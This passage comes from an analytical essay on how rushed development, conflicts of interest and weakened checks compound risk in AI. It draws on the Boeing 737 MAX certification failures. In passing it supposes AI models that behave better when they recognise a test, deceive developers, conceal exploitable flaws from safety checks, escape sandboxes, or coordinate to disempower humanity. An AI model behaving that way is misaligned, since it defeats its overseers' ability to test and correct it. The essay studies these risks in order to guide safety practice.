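| Only the engineers hurry | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Only the testers hurry | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Both hurry | 20% | 40% | 8% |

The engineers' errors have doubled and the share of errors that testers miss has quadrupled, so failures are eight times as common. Someone who studied only the engineers or only the testers would expect a much smaller increase.

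Multiplying average rates also gives the wrong answer. If the company is under pressure for half of its systems, 15% of all its systems contain a serious error. An auditor who plants known errors in randomly chosen systems will find that the checks miss 25% on average. The product of these averages is 3.75%, but the true failure rate is halfway between 1% and 8%, or 4.5%. The product is too low because the checks are weakest in the systems that have the most errors. In general,

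failure rate = (average *e*) × (average *m*) + Cov(*e*, *m*),

where *e* is the chance that a system contains a serious error and *m* is the chance that the checks miss it. Cov(*e*, *m*) is their covariance, which is positive if *e* and *m* tend to be high in the same systems. A fault tree invites the same mistake, because multiplying the chances under an AND gate is correct only if they are independent.

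The gap can be much larger if pressure is rare but severe. If one system in ten is so rushed that it has a 50% chance of an error and an 80% chance that the checks miss it, while the rest match the top row, the average chances are 14% and 17%. Their product is 2.4%, less than half the true rate of 4.9%.

Adding another check helps less than it seems to if the same pressure weakens the new check too. A second check as good as the first would cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% in calm conditions, but only from 8% to 3.2% when everyone is rushing, even if the two checks have no blind spots in common.

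A common cause can also reduce risk. A company that knows it has been hurrying may check its work harder than usual, as OpenAI did when it paused training in August 2026. If extra checking of the rushed systems cut the share of errors missed to 5%, those systems would fail 1% of the time, no more often than the others. The risk is greatest when the cause of the errors also hides the need for better checks.

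### How the obstacles met in the Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how competition, conflicts of interest and misjudged warnings contributed to both crashes.

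The plane's new, larger engines affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, until the pilots could no longer recover.

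Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo and wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required this training. The discount would have cost Boeing $200 million on Southwest's firm orders, and nearly $400 million if the airline used all its options to buy more.

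Boeing's wish to avoid simulator training influenced the design and weakened the checks on it. In 2013, managers rejected an engineer's request for a computed airspeed indicator to compare with the measured speed, because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. That year, employees planned to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing had also cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the plane's electronics to save money.

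The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived "undue pressure". At least four of these representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA, though the rules did not require them to.

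Others at Boeing had noticed the danger. In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in 2016, an engineer asked whether its repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague answered that it probably was not. The chief project engineer approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016 without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how the test pilot had fared. Boeing did not redo its failure analysis after this change. Much as at OpenAI in July 2026, the people making the decision lacked information that their colleagues had.

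Relying on one sensor was mainly a theory failure, because the software did what its designers had specified. But Boeing's requirements also said that MCAS must "not interfere with dive recovery". It did interfere, because the engineers lost this sound rule somewhere between the requirements and the detailed design.

A cockpit alert is a clearer case of implementation failure. The approved design included a warning for when the two sensors disagreed, but the software linked it to an optional display, so the warning was not working on more than 80% of the planes. Boeing tested the software in 2015 and missed the fault. It discovered the fault in 2017, and one of its representatives agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes without a working alert. The alert was not classed as critical to safety, and it is hard to know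 whether a working one would have saved either flight.

Democratic staff who were looking for failures wrote the committee's report, but other investigators support its main findings. A panel from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel criticised the FAA's "limited involvement" and found undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the panel also found the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS. The FAA's own review of the plane's return to service (FAA, 2021) lists the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

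The 737 MAX is a single case, and investigators examined it because it was a disaster. It is good evidence that the obstacles can reinforce each other, but it is little help in estimating how often they do.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Aircraft makers have decades of experience with sensor failures, and Boeing's engineers could have removed MCAS's main weakness by having it compare both sensors. AI developers have much less experience to draw on. They also face less outside control. An American AI company can release a model without the kind of certification Boeing needed from the FAA before it could sell the MAX.

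MCAS was also a fixed program that could not tell a test from a real flight, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

Other differences favour AI. If a model runs on an AI company's own servers, the company can replace it within days, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update, whereas the MAX was still out of service after 18 months. AI companies can also run millions of trials without risking anyone's life, provided that the sandbox works. But every copy of a faulty model has the same fault, so many copies could go wrong at once. Regulators could ground the MAX after its second crash because plane crashes are obvious and happen one at a time.

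### Whether developers' own losses would keep them careful

A company that suffers from its own accidents has a good reason to build its safeguards properly. Boeing's crashes led regulators to ground its best-selling jet and cost the company billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). The prospect of such losses probably prevents many accidents, but it has little effect on managers who believe their product is safe.

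Even a company that judges the danger correctly may accept too much of it. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a "dangerous valley" in which an AI system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society.

In a hypothetical case, a release is worth $10 billion to the developer and another $10 billion to its customers, but an accident would cost the developer $50 billion and everyone else $450 billion. On average, the developer gains by releasing the system if the chance of an accident is below 20%, while society as a whole gains only if it is below 4%. If the chance is between 4% and 20%, the developer gains from a release that leaves society worse off.

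Safety work can therefore do harm if it reduces the risk only partly. At a 30% risk, this developer would withhold the system. If better safeguards cut the risk to 10%, it would release the system, and society would lose $30 billion on average. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing rules that let a regulator block such releases. Making the developer pay for all the damage would also help, but few companies could pay $500 billion.

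### Flaws that show and flaws that stay hidden

Serious flaws often make an AI system fail visibly, so a badly built system may be most likely either not to work or to misbehave so openly that nobody would release it. This is a strong objection to premise 7, and some evidence supports it. For instance, OpenAI's reversed reward in 2019 was obvious from the model's output.

But people repair the flaws they can see, so most of the flaws in a released system can be silent even if most of the original flaws were obvious. For example, a system might have 100 serious flaws, of which 90 are obvious and 10 are silent. If testers find and repair all the obvious flaws and half of the silent ones, the released system has five serious flaws, all of them silent.

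Flaws in safeguards are especially likely to go unnoticed because safeguards are idle most of the time. The broken alert on the 737 MAX made no difference to any flight on which the sensors agreed. In the invented payments example, the missing approval step even made card payments a little faster.

A visible failure also helps only if the company finds its cause. A team in a hurry may keep patching the symptoms until the system passes its tests. If each patch leaves the underlying flaw in place but has a 5% chance of hiding it from the tests, the team has a 64% chance of hiding it within 20 patches.

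### Designs that tolerate errors

A good design should not depend on perfect builders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, makes a remark that supports this objection in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, and says people could probably use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

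Yudkowsky's analogy is to the activation function, a small calculation that neural networks repeat many times. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, which is complicated and fragile. Researchers later popularised max(*x*, 0), which is much simpler and works far better. If a safe design turned out to be as simple and sturdy, the argument in seven premises would be much weaker.

A sound design can still fail if it is built with errors, so it matters how many errors it can survive. If a safeguard has ten parts, each with an independent 5% chance of containing a serious error, a design that fails when any part is faulty has a 40% chance of failing. A design that survives one faulty part, but not two, has a 9% chance. Pressure still affects this more tolerant design. If hurrying doubles the chance of an error in each part to 10%, its chance of failing triples to 26%.

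People can also use up a design's tolerance for error. NASA kept flying the shuttle after it had stopped treating the second O-ring as a reliable backup, and Boeing fitted two sensors but had MCAS use only one. MIRI's essay compares a very capable AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its designers' protections remain in place. Tolerance therefore helps most if someone is responsible for noticing when a backup has stopped working and has the authority to act.

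### Whether AI will find the mistakes

AI already finds software flaws faster than people can repair them, and it may get much better at checking training environments and safeguards. In the example where both engineers and testers hurry, an AI reviewer that caught 90% of the remaining errors would lower the failure rate from 8% to 0.8%. If the reviewer missed 30% of those errors because it shared the misunderstandings behind them, and caught 90% of the rest, the rate would be about 3%.

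This objection is strongest against the argument from human error, but it also weakens the argument from competition. If AI could write and test the three-week repair to the card route in an afternoon, the team with the Monday deadline would no longer have a reason to skip it. But rivals would also be working faster, so even an afternoon might come to seem too long a delay.

AI help is less effective against conflicts of interest and bias. Reviewers at Anthropic dismissed some correct automated warnings about training environments, and a better detector would not have changed their minds unless it was also more convincing. Relying on an AI to check the safeguards meant to restrain it, or a close copy of it, would also be risky, because a model that had learned to misbehave might not report a flaw it could exploit.

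### Repairs after release and the single-attempt claim

Most software companies expect to repair some errors after release. This works if the first failures are small and the company responds quickly. It did not work for the 737 MAX. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed three months later. Guest and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to change or withdraw an AI system after release, in case serious problems emerge.

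Some failures might leave nobody able to fix them. In the essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that people must align AI correctly on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if misaligned, because they would not get another attempt.

This would make even low failure rates alarming. If ten such systems followed one another and each had a 1% chance of failing permanently, the chance of at least one permanent failure would be about 10%. If each had an 8% chance, it would be about 57%.

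Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but gives several reasons why those lessons may not apply to stronger ones. Developers can train an AI only in conditions where its mistakes are survivable, so its good behaviour has to extend to conditions where they are not. Some problems may first appear at a high level of capability, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its developers. Others may return after a patch has suppressed them. Developers could try to provoke these problems early, in a laboratory, but they would first have to predict them.

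This probably does not settle the matter. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) ties the critical attempt to the moment when AI could disempower humanity if it tried. One AI might do this alone, several might do it by coordinating, or many might do it by seeking power separately. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent the first case by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI. The other cases are harder to prevent, partly because that resistance may depend on powerful AI.

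An attempt can also be critical without being very dangerous. Carlsmith's example is sipping from a new bottle of water. If the water contained deadly poison, the drinker wouldn't get a second chance, but poison is so unlikely that this doesn't matter. People have also succeeded at difficult things on the first try, such as landing on the Moon, after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough.

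Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the critical attempt has to succeed, but expects developers to learn a lot from experiments and earlier failures. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where readers debated whether such replies miss the point. Some argued that showing developers can learn something beforehand does not show they can learn enough. One example was the Maginot Line, the border defences France built after the First World War, which failed to stop Germany in 1940. A reader pointed out that Germany's successful plan was also a single attempt.

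Practice should carry over better for implementation failures than for theory failures. Engineers can use a harmless program to find an open route out of a sandbox. They can also detect a leak of the chain of thought while training a weak model, if the stronger model will use the same software. A company that rehearsed its whole process could remove many errors before any critical attempt, but only if it acted on what it found. One commenter on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* says that at least two people had worked out how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode before one did in 1986. By this account, which cites no documents, the authorities thought a technical repair too expensive and instead told operators to avoid the dangerous conditions. The control system did not display the value that operators needed to follow that instruction.
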